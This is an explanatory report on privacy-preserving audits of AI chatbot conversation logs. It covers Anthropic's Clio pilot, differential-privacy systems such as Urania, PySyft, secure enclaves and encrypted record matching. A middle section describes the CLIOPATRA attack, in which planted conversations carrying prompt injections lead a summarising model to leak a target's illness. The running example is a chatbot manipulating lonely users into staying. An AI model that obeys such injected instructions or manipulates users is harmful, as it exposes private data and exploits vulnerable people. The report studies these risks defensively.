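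They also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. The facet on the stakes of a task scored 0.75. This check can catch a question to which Claude always gives the same answer, but a facet with random answers would also get a perfect score.

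Anthropic's researchers handle such problems by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this on Claude's traffic, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they could practise only on WildChat. When a question went wrong on Claude conversations, nobody in the pilot could read them to find out why. This also ruled out the kind of check that METR made in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). METR could read the Claude Code transcripts it analysed, so it opened 100 messages that its software had classed as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes.

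### Why rare behaviour disappears

Suppose Claude tries to stop a user from leaving in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. If the minimum group size were 50, no cluster describing them could appear in the results. Anthropic has not said what the pilot's minimum was, but plans to raise it substantially in future studies to protect users better.

The system merges some clusters that are too small to release, so the 25 cases could end up in a larger cluster about friendly endings, with a description that doesn't mention them. The auditor would then see an ordinary cluster and no sign that anything was missing.

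A fixed-choice facet is more informative here than a missing open-ended cluster, because the auditor can use it to put an upper limit on the true rate if the company reports "fewer than 50" instead of leaving the category out. If Claude recognised every case, fewer than 50 in 250,000 would let the auditor conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 4,000, which might be good enough for some claims.

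Minimums also limit how finely she can break down results for a more common behaviour. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would appear 250 times in the sample, which is enough to report. If those cases were spread evenly over ten countries, each country would have 25, and none of the country figures could be reported.

A sample of about 620,000 conversations would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least 50 cases of the 1-in-10,000 behaviour. This would cost roughly $300 at the 2024 price, though a study with many facets or a newer model could cost more. The cases would also have to come from enough different accounts to meet the minimum for a cluster. If five heavy users produced all of them, the cluster would fall short of that minimum however large the sample was.

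She could also ask the company to filter the conversations first. If 1 in 100 mentions loneliness and all the cases occur in those, the rate among them is 1 in 100, and 50,000 such conversations would contain about 500 cases. To collect that many conversations, the company would have to search about 5 million. Tamkin and colleagues used a similar method before the 2024 US election, using Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting and then Clio to group them. However, the study would leave out any lonely user whom the filter missed.

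Anthropic's safety staff face fewer limits. When they use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace results back to accounts. This is how they found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write search-engine spam. The company can therefore investigate a pattern among a handful of accounts that would not show up for an outside auditor using the research version. Even without the minimums, Tamkin and colleagues think Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

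### How independent the pilot was

Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outside researchers of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, and their contracts let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. But Anthropic controlled nearly every step between the questions and the conclusions.

It chose the three groups partly for expertise it lacked and partly because it already knew them and trusted them to tolerate the problems of a pilot. That makes sense for a first trial but would be a bad way to choose auditors, since a group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Researchers have already admitted to this kind of pressure in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

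Anthropic also ran the queries, so that the raw conversations never left its servers. This is a strong reason that most users would probably accept. But as a result, outsiders have to take the company's word that the sample was random and that the system ran the agreed questions on all of it.

Anthropic also paid for the runs and for some of the practice on WildChat, while a Stanford seed grant supported Shao and colleagues' work. Money is the least worrying part of the arrangement, because a university could easily pay for such a study. If the 2024 price still held, processing 250,000 conversations would cost about $120. Staff time is scarcer. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and it alone decides how many studies its staff can support.

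Anthropic's review of the results is harder to judge. Its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to release and told the researchers the reason for each redaction. The redactions were small, especially compared with those in METR's October report on Anthropic's research. Of the four grounds for reviewing the write-ups, "research accuracy" is the easiest for a company to apply too broadly, because it could call almost any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic says it used this ground to ask for corrections to descriptions of how Insights works.

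None of the findings published so far is very embarrassing for Anthropic, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if a group reported that Claude was manipulating people. Anthropic could remove the whole facet if it suspected that the question was badly phrased, as it did with one of Oxford's facets. It may well have been right about that facet, but an auditor would want someone other than the company to decide.

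Anthropic's own researchers also see much more than the outside groups, which each got one run on one period. A new system samples conversations every day, which lets the company track changes by the day and even by the hour, according to its June report on AI and the economy (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study OpenAI published of its own logs a year earlier. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details. Five automated classifiers then labelled each message, for instance by topic or by whether it was for work, using some earlier messages in the conversation as context. The researchers saw only the labels. They had tested the classifiers on public conversations, so this study too did not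 check them directly on private ones.

The method uses fixed categories instead of open-ended clusters, which avoids exaggerated descriptions and shifting boundaries, but the classifiers could only find what those categories covered. If ChatGPT had started discouraging people from saying goodbye, the classifiers would have put those messages under an existing topic and nobody would have noticed. Insights is more likely to find something the researchers had not thought of, if it is common enough.

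The results also suggest that rates from one company shouldn't be applied to another. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier study found it in 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude figure leaving out conversations unrelated to work.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. An earlier ranking based on online posts had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, perhaps because people post about such experiences more than about fixing an email. But ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. The study left out under-18s, logged-out users, people who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations.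 An auditor worried about emotional dependence would particularly want to see some of this missing data.

Six of the ChatGPT study's seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI, some of them alongside a university post, so it was not an outside audit, though Harvard's ethics board approved the work. The part most useful to auditors is the data clean room, a secure environment where the researchers could link people's ChatGPT use to their jobs and education without seeing individual records. The job and education data came from public sources and covered some of the roughly 130,000 users in a separate sample. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that the clean room ran only queries approved in advance and gave results only for groups of at least 100 users.

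An auditor could use a clean room to study whether a chatbot treats lonely users differently. She would ask volunteers to fill in a loneliness questionnaire and allow the company to link their answers to their conversations. The clean room would then report how often the chatbot discouraged the lonelier and the less lonely volunteers from ending a conversation, without showing her anyone's chats. If the clean room reported only on groups of at least 100 users, she would need at least 100 people in each group, and more volunteers if she also wanted to compare men with women or new users with old ones.

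## Limiting what results reveal about any person

Minimum group sizes stop an auditor from asking about one user at a time, but someone may still be able to learn something about that user from the results. A reader of a published study may already know a lot about her and be looking for more.

### How a summary can expose someone

The simplest risk is a description that is too specific. A cluster about marriage problems in one recognisable church would reveal something sensitive about the congregation's members without naming any of them.

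As with the engineers' pay in the EDPB's example, subtraction can reveal a withheld number. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. The system leaves out the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm in itself, since the reader doesn't know whose conversation it was, although someone who had written the other 99 would be much closer to knowing.

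Several studies together could also reveal more about a person than any one alone. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It says it would reconsider if studies followed users over time, which a study of growing possessiveness would have to do.

### The test at Imperial College London

Before publishing the data from its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or break the protections in some other way. Anthropic gave it $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more, and a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

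Anthropic modelled its attacker on the "motivated intruder" described by the UK's data-protection regulator, a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. This attacker has the most capable AI models, knows how the system works and what the researchers asked, and can search the web and public records. The attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to their use of Claude, reveals a sensitive fact about a person or a small group, or exposes an organisation's confidential plans. It can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people would be more serious than doing the same for a cluster about swimming.

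The lab identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated phrases unique to the software. Anthropic removed nothing, since the link did not point to any person or organisation. Besides raising the minimum group size, Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive phrases and to try the lab's method on future data before release.

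Specialists tried for two weeks to identify users from these clusters and failed, which is good evidence that an ordinary reader could not do it either. But the lab received finished results, so it could not test what happens when an attacker influences the conversations that go into them. Anthropic's threat model also covers only outsiders who work from what the company publishes.

### What planted conversations can draw out

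An attacker who can add conversations is much more dangerous, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not the real one.

The attacker plants conversations similar to the target's so that the system clusters them together. The minimum group size then doesn't protect the target, because the attacker wrote all the other conversations in the group. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection, which can make the model reveal the target's private detail in the cluster's summary.

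Annamalai and colleagues invented 100 people who had told a chatbot about an illness, and ran the attack on each in turn among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had to pick the disease from a list. A model that guessed from these details without seeing any summaries was right for 22% of targets. The attack beat that rate with every family of models they used to run Clio.

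| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, if the attacker always guessed | Answered when sure, knowing one symptom | Answered when sure, knowing five symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma (Google) | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Llama (Meta) | 42% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 39% | 17% | 26% |

In the last two columns, the attacker answered only when a disease appeared in a summary that matched the target. Only one of these answers was wrong. The five-symptom test used a new set of invented people, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

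Claude protected users best, perhaps because Anthropic had written Clio's prompts for it. In about half of the conversations, Claude left out the disease when it first summarised what the user wanted, so the later steps could not reveal it. Across the four families, the automated privacy check passed all 163 summaries from which the attacker had learned a disease in the five-symptom test, and gave more than half of them its top mark. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information. Each of those details is common on its own, but an attacker looking for a particular 47-year-old man with a rare combination of symptoms will recognise him.

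The attack can also disguise the disease in an innocent-looking sentence. With Claude, this version worked on 25 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised version. The human reviewers in Anthropic's pilot might well have let such a sentence through, though the experiment did not test human reviewers.

Larger samples greatly reduced the risk. With Claude and five known symptoms, the attacker learned the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At the largest size the attacker made no wrong guesses, although that covers only two people. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot was two and a half times that size, so the rate there would probably be lower still. But a low average does not lessen the harm to the people whose illness is revealed.

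These results come from laboratory experiments with invented patients and an attacker who knew which models the system used. Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped develop Urania, a rival to Clio. That connection is no reason to doubt the measurements, but other researchers should repeat them.

### Whether anyone could plant enough conversations

Anthropic considers it possible to plant conversations but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, end up in the same cluster and pass automated and human review. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring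 better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to the system.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant many conversations, possibly millions, and that malicious users reportedly do this routinely. They also argue that opening the system to outside researchers creates a new kind of attacker, since a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance could know the study's details in advance and plant conversations to match. They think a privacy test is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

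Sampling protects a particular person better than this reply suggests. Suppose a study samples 1 in 1,000 conversations and needs 50 to form a cluster. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker planted. An attacker willing to expose anyone would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues have so far tested only one target at a time.

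Anthropic is therefore probably right that nobody used the pilot to expose a chosen user. Its argument will weaken as more outsiders take part, because they will know the questions and perhaps the dates. Neither the review of each study's design nor the practice run on WildChat would catch someone who asked an ordinary question and planted conversations only in Claude. An easy precaution would be to settle the questions first and then choose a past period at random, unless the audit needs specific dates.

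An attacker who can add records can defeat a minimum group size. Researchers have known this for decades, as the privacy consultant Ted pointed out in *Research highlight*, a blog post about the attack. Before the pilot, Ted thought Clio might not need a stronger guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since published the pilot's data.

### A guarantee that covers planted conversations

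Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's methods. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as one user's conversation. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ, such as 1 in 100,000. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the conversation as without it. An attacker who was 50% sure the conversation was in the data could be at most 62% sure after reading the results.

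The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. It holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation, because those conversations are in both D and D′.

However, differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If a study finds that most people who ask about a certain drug have diabetes, a reader can infer that a neighbour who takes the drug probably has diabetes, whether or not the neighbour ever used the chatbot. The guarantee also covers only the published results. The company still holds the conversations, and its models still process them.

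### How Urania writes summaries without seeing conversations

Written descriptions can have this guarantee too. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that keeps the conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions.

1. **Private clustering.** As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and the system turns the summary into an embedding. A differentially private version of k-means then finds the cluster centres, and each conversation goes to the nearest one.
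2. **Noisy sizes.** The system adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. **Noisy keyword counts.** For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts them, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
4. **Summaries from keywords alone.** Another model receives only these keywords and writes a title and a two-sentence description.

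The last step does not reduce privacy further, because nothing calculated solely from differentially private results can weaken their guarantee. Instructions planted in conversations could influence which keywords the first model picks for those conversations, but they could not make the second model repeat a conversation it has never seen. The keyword list needs protection too, since an unusual word could identify someone. Liu and colleagues built the list either from public conversations or with a private method that selects words from many conversations.

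The Urania paper tested its system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio were also covered by Urania. The total ε in the table is the sum of the privacy budgets for the cluster centres, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
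| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the weakest protection to about 300 with the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the private clustering, which found fewer usable centres as the noise increased. Even an ε of 5 is a weak formal limit, since e^5 is about 148.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A language model that compared the two systems' summaries still chose Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence that the summaries are useful, because when the model scored them separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. Liu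 and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward broad categories and that people would be more likely to notice what is missing.

A newer system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), may work better for auditors who know their questions in advance. It starts from those questions, sorts each conversation into categories that would help answer them, and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. In a test, an AI agent answered fixed questions about WildChat using only what each system released. At an ε of 1, it got 63% right with SHIP and 6% with Urania. The test favours SHIP, since Liu and colleagues designed Urania for open-ended exploration. SHIP's score also dropped to 53% when ε rose to 5, although less noise should have helped, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

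### How well Urania protects people

Liu and colleagues tested Urania's privacy with 200 runs on small sets of invented conversations. In half the runs, the set included one sensitive medical conversation. They used a detector to guess which runs these were, based on how closely any published summary resembled that conversation. The AUROC was 0.53 for Urania, at an ε of 21, and 0.58 for the copy of Clio. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the detector was too weak to show which system was safer, and with only 200 runs the difference between them could easily be random.

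The planted-conversation attack is a tougher test. Against Clio running on Claude, the attacker's confident answers were always right. Against Urania, they were right 48% of the time with an ε of 25 and 65% of the time with an ε of 50. When Urania ran on Qwen with an ε of 50, they were still always right. Annamalai and colleagues had made the test harder for Urania by giving it a list of diseases as its keywords.

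An ε of 25 guarantees almost no privacy, because the formal limit on what results can reveal about a person grows with e^ε, and e^25 is about 72 billion. Urania therefore protected people much better at this setting than the formal limit guarantees, but that extra protection may not hold against a cleverer attack.

### What the noise does to a count

Suppose the auditor wants only the number of conversations in which the chatbot asked a user not to leave. The usual method adds Laplace noise, a random number that is most often close to zero, to this count. The scale of the noise is the largest change that one protected record can make to the count, divided by ε. The noise is within about three times this scale 95% of the time.

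One conversation can change the count by 1. With an ε of 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and stays within about ±6. That changes a true count of 2,500 by less than a quarter of a percent, which is harmless, but it could change a true count of 25 by 24%.

But this protects only one conversation, and a lonely user may have many similar ones. If each user may contribute up to 20 conversations, protecting the whole user increases the noise to about ±120. A count of 2,500 would still be accurate to within 5%, but a count of 25 would be too noisy to use.

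Every further question uses more of the budget. Without a limit, an auditor could ask for the same count hundreds of times and average out the noise. Under basic composition, the simplest way to track the total, the ε values add up, so twenty questions at an ε of 0.5 use a total of 10. In the worst case, an attacker who was 50% sure of something about a person could then become 99.995% sure. To keep the total at 0.5, the auditor could give each question an ε of 0.025, but the noise on each count would grow to ±120 for single conversations and ±2,400 for whole users.

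A well-designed question uses less of the privacy budget. If each conversation gets exactly one of ten answers, the ten counts together use no more of the budget than a single count would, because adding a conversation changes only one of them.

Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for people who have many. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million image conversations with Gemini. Its guarantee also covered single conversations, but the total ε was 0.04 or less, so someone with 20 conversations in the study would have had an ε of at most 0.8. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe another Google system whose guarantee covers each user as a whole, with an ε of 1 for discovering categories. That system also caps how much any one user can add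 to the counts.

Clipping each user to one conversation would bring the noise back down to ±6 but discard most of heavy users' conversations. Counting users instead of conversations would suit this audit better. If the company's computers check all of a user's conversations and record only whether the chatbot ever asked her to stay, she can change the count by at most 1, however much she chats.

### Counting a harm that almost nobody experiences

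Differential privacy can reveal more about rare harms than a minimum group size does. If 25 of 250,000 conversations showed a harmful behaviour, a minimum of 50 would hide the exact number. With differential privacy and an ε of 0.5, the company could publish a figure within about 6 of the true 25, so the auditor would know that the behaviour was real and roughly how common it was. This assumes that protecting single conversations is enough.

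This works only for a harm she has thought of in advance. Urania skips small clusters, and its keyword list might not contain a word for an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. Chen and colleagues found that categories discovered from the data can also disappear when they are rare. SHIP partly makes up for this by using a model to suggest missing categories from general knowledge, but the model may not suggest a new harm either. When SHIP was used to report the sequence of topics in each conversation, it produced too many short sequences and missed the long ones, even at an ε of 10. An auditor studying how a chatbot gradually wins someone's trust could face the same problem.

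A larger sample helps because the noise stays the same size while the count grows. With 2.5 million conversations, the auditor could expect a count of about 250 ± 6. If the protection must cover whole users, who may each contribute up to 20 conversations, the auditor would need about 25 million conversations to get 2,500 ± 120. A large AI company has that many, but the cost of running a model over them would rise in proportion to their number.

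The classifier may be a bigger problem than the noise. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, it will add about 25 false cases to the 25 real ones, an error about four times as large as the ±6 from the noise. Differential privacy doesn't let the auditor fix this by reading the flagged conversations, because it is designed to keep real conversations from the auditor.

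## Running an audit on data nobody may read

In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers wrote the questions, but the company's system did the analysis. An auditor can take over more of that work by writing the program that analyzes the conversations, without reading any of them. She sends the program to the company, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the result it has agreed to release.

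### Sending code to the records

The nonprofit OpenMined built PySyft, a free Python library, for this purpose. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the procedure. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot asks people not to leave would follow it like this.

1. **Loading.** The company sets up a PySyft server and loads its conversation log. It also uploads mock data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
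2. **Writing the code.** The auditor downloads the mock data and uses it to write a program that finds goodbyes, classifies the chatbot's replies and counts the ones that ask the user to stay.
3. **Submission.** She sends the company the program, which amounts to asking permission to answer one question.
4. **Approval.** Someone at the company reads the code and accepts or refuses it. The company can also approve requests automatically.
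5. **Execution and release.** The server runs the approved program on the real log, and the auditor downloads the answer.

Older arrangements are slower or more restrictive. At the US government's research data centres, researchers must enter a secure building without their own electronics and leave without their results, which an employee provides after a review. A company can build an API for outside researchers, but they can run only the queries that the company designed it to support. With PySyft, the auditor could request an analysis that Anthropic's system did not offer, such as following each account over three months to see whether the chatbot becomes possessive.

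Mock data show an auditor what the columns look like but not how people talk. If real users say "kids are up, gotta run" and the mock users all say "goodbye", her program will run without an error and miss most of the goodbyes. She can't open the real conversations to find out why the count is low. She could reduce the risk by also developing the program on donated chats and having it report how many conversations ended with no recognisable goodbye.

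The company worries instead that an approved program might reveal more than it seems to. Someone could hide a user's words in a long table of statistics, and a reviewer might miss them. PySyft can therefore add differential privacy to every result, with a privacy budget that the company sets. This also lets the company decide how precise the answer is, and a very small budget would make a count of rare cases useless.

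### What Dailymotion and LinkedIn allowed

PySyft's best-known deployments came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack live. Its members wanted outsiders to be able to check whether recommendation algorithms push people towards extremist material. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to the video platform Dailymotion and to LinkedIn in a project that ended in November 2023. Beers and Toner also mention a collaboration with Twitter, but the case study does not list it among the deployments.

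| | Dailymotion | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Videos and how strongly the algorithm recommended them | Users' interactions with the recommendation system |
| What the outsiders received | Mock data and approved results | Approved results |
| What the company could see | The researchers' question and code | The researchers' queries |
| What they learned | The algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos | Descriptive statistics for later projects |

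At Dailymotion, the researchers asked whether videos with a higher "suggestiveness" score got more promotion. The company reviewed their code and explanation, then let the code run. Because the researchers never saw the data, neither side needed an extensive legal review. This is an advantage over embedding evaluators, who have to negotiate contracts.

The finding itself is harder to use because Beers and Toner report it without the number of videos or the size of any difference, so a reader can't tell how small an effect the researchers could have detected. The finding also concerns suggestive videos, while the Christchurch Call was mainly concerned with violent extremism. Dailymotion could have refused the question, so the project shows only that a willing company can open its records this way.

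The case study goes too far in claiming that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. OpenMined evidently supplied the text, which also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Conversations are also harder to audit than video records. A video already has tags and a score, but a conversation has nothing to count until a model has read and judged it, and the model's mistakes then carry over into the audit.

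Beers and Toner accept that the company's veto is a problem. They want laws that would make companies run important studies they would prefer to decline. They cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Article 40 of the DSA already does much the same for the largest platforms in the EU. Remote querying would fit such a law well, because a regulator could order a company to run a particular program without ordering it to hand over any conversations.

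### Sealing the computation inside a chip

On an ordinary PySyft server, the company can see whatever the auditor sends. That is a drawback if she brings secret test questions or a list of people who reported loneliness in a health survey. A secure enclave can hide each party's data from the other. This protection depends on attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running.

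1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and is supposed to ensure that nobody can read it. Anyone can use the matching public key to encrypt data that only this chip can open.
2. The auditor and the company agree on a program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The chip loads the program into encrypted memory. Even an administrator with full control of the rest of the machine can't read what is inside.
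4. The chip computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expected.
5. If the hashes match, they encrypt their data for the enclave and send it. The enclave runs the program and releases only the result that both have approved.

In the UK AI Safety Institute's trial with Anthropic, an enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the evaluation code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read this code. The trial used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved but expect that the largest models will need "significant engineering work". One obstacle was that enclaves originally covered only a computer's main processor, but Nvidia's newer graphics chips, on which most large models run, can now also be part of the protected area,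 according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program works well. If the agreed classifier mistakes every friendly farewell for manipulation, the certificate showing that this classifier produced the result will still be valid. Auditors also can't tell what a program does from its hash unless somebody has read the source code and confirmed that it produces software with that hash.

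The hardware can fail too. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid signatures for software that never ran in an enclave. In 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, in an attack they named TEE.fail. They needed physical access to the machine, which is somewhat reassuring for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and worries about remote hackers. An auditor has more reason to worry, because the company she is auditing may own the building where the enclave runs. She would be safer if an independent data centre hosted the machine.

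### Combining records from two organisations

Some harms don't appear in an AI company's records. OpenMined gives the example of a teenager who skips dinner because a picture in a social media app made her feel insecure. The app's owner knows that she saw the picture but not that she skipped dinner. Similarly, a chatbot company might know which users got a guilt-inducing reply, while a university knows who scored high on a loneliness questionnaire. Neither is allowed to show its list to the other.

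The two parties could put both lists into an enclave, or they could use cryptography alone and avoid having to trust a chip. xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes a demonstration by a team at the US Census Bureau using Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google that finds the people who appear on both lists and adds up a number attached to each of them.

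Suppose a government agency wants to know whether a model it uses to make predictions about people is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The agency knows which predictions were right but doesn't have data on people's ethnicity, which the Census Bureau holds. The agency marks each person 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the Bureau prepares a list of the people in one group.

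Each side scrambles its identifiers with a secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so a person on both lists gets the same code on each, and the Bureau can match the codes without learning whose they are. The agency also encrypts its ones and zeros in a way that lets the Bureau add them without decrypting them. The Bureau adds the values for the matching codes and returns the total, which only the agency can decrypt.

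Both sides now know the number of matches, N, and the agency also knows how many of the model's predictions for those people were correct, K. The accuracy for the group is K ÷ N, so if 2,000 people matched and the model was right about 1,700 of them, its accuracy would be 85%. The agency then repeats the procedure for the next group and compares the results.

Much of the work is repetition, because the agency has to run its entire list through the protocol again for each group. Six age bands for each of two sexes would take 12 runs. xD's demonstration showed that the calculation works, but it used only public data, so no real secrets were at risk.

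The same method could work for the chatbot. The company would mark each user with a 1 if the chatbot had ever asked them not to leave, and the university would supply its list of lonely volunteers. If 45 of 300 matched users had a 1, the rate would be 15%, which the university could compare with the rate among less lonely volunteers. The data clean room from OpenAI's study could answer the same question, but the volunteers' loneliness scores would have to enter the company's environment. With Private Join and Compute, the company would learn how many lonely volunteers it had as users, but not who they were.

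However, the protocol gives the total to the side that supplied the numbers, which here is the company being audited. The university would have to trust the company to pass on the total and to have filled in the ones and zeros honestly. The company could also cheat to find out who is lonely. If it ran the protocol once with Anna on its list and once without her, and the number of matches fell by one, it would know that Anna was lonely. Adding noise to the totals and limiting the number of runs would protect her.

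Private Join and Compute is one form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Another form splits each number into random parts. A clinic with a patient's score of 7 might give one computer 112 and another −105, and neither computer can work out the score from its part alone. Each computer adds up its parts for all the patients, and adding the two sums gives the true total. This protects patients only as long as the operators of the two computers don't combine their parts.

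Cryptographic methods suit counts and averages. Running a large language model on encrypted text takes so much more computation that an auditor would normally have the company classify the conversations on its own computers first, then encrypt only the resulting labels. Encryption keeps those labels private, but any classification errors remain in the encrypted data.

### Services whose provider cannot read the content

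In the cases so far, the company could read its own logs even though outsiders could not. Apple, Google and Meta now also run AI services whose user data they are not supposed to be able to read. These are Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, Google's Private AI Compute, and WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarise messages. The user's device encrypts each request so that only an attested server can open it.

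An outside reviewer doesn't need to see anyone's data to check a promise that user requests won't be stored or sent elsewhere. Apple, for example, publishes the software that its Private Cloud Compute servers run, and a device is meant to refuse any server whose attestation does not match a published version. A reviewer can search that software for any way it could store a request or send it elsewhere. If she finds one, the promise is false for every user, so she doesn't need to sample conversations.

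According to the LessWrong essay, these services don't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption between two people. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and whatever system monitors for abuse. The abuse monitor deserves most of a reviewer's attention, because its legitimate purpose involves reading requests and reporting on them. The reviewer would want to know exactly what it can send out of the enclave, and to whom.

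OpenAI is testing a similar system for businesses, called Private Inference. It presented the system at its developer conference in September 2026 and announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had started trying it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and replies stay encrypted for everyone outside an isolated, attested environment. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date. Outsiders can't check the privacy claim until OpenAI publishes at least the design and the software.

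If Private Inference works as described, it will go further than zero data retention, which OpenAI already offers to eligible business customers. Under zero data retention, the company promises not to keep prompts and replies after answering, but its systems can read them in the meantime. In both cases, the company would have no log for an auditor to query later. A court couldn't order the company to produce 20 million conversations either, because the company wouldn't have kept them.

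### Logs that the customer keeps

AI companies have their own reason to want logs. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record will probably miss such a pattern.

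Anthropic therefore announced in June 2026 that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models for 30 days. Banks, law firms and other businesses with strict confidentiality rules objected. In response, Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November. The logs are still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's cloud account and under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes "occasional 15-minute scans". On Amazon's Bedrock service and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards.

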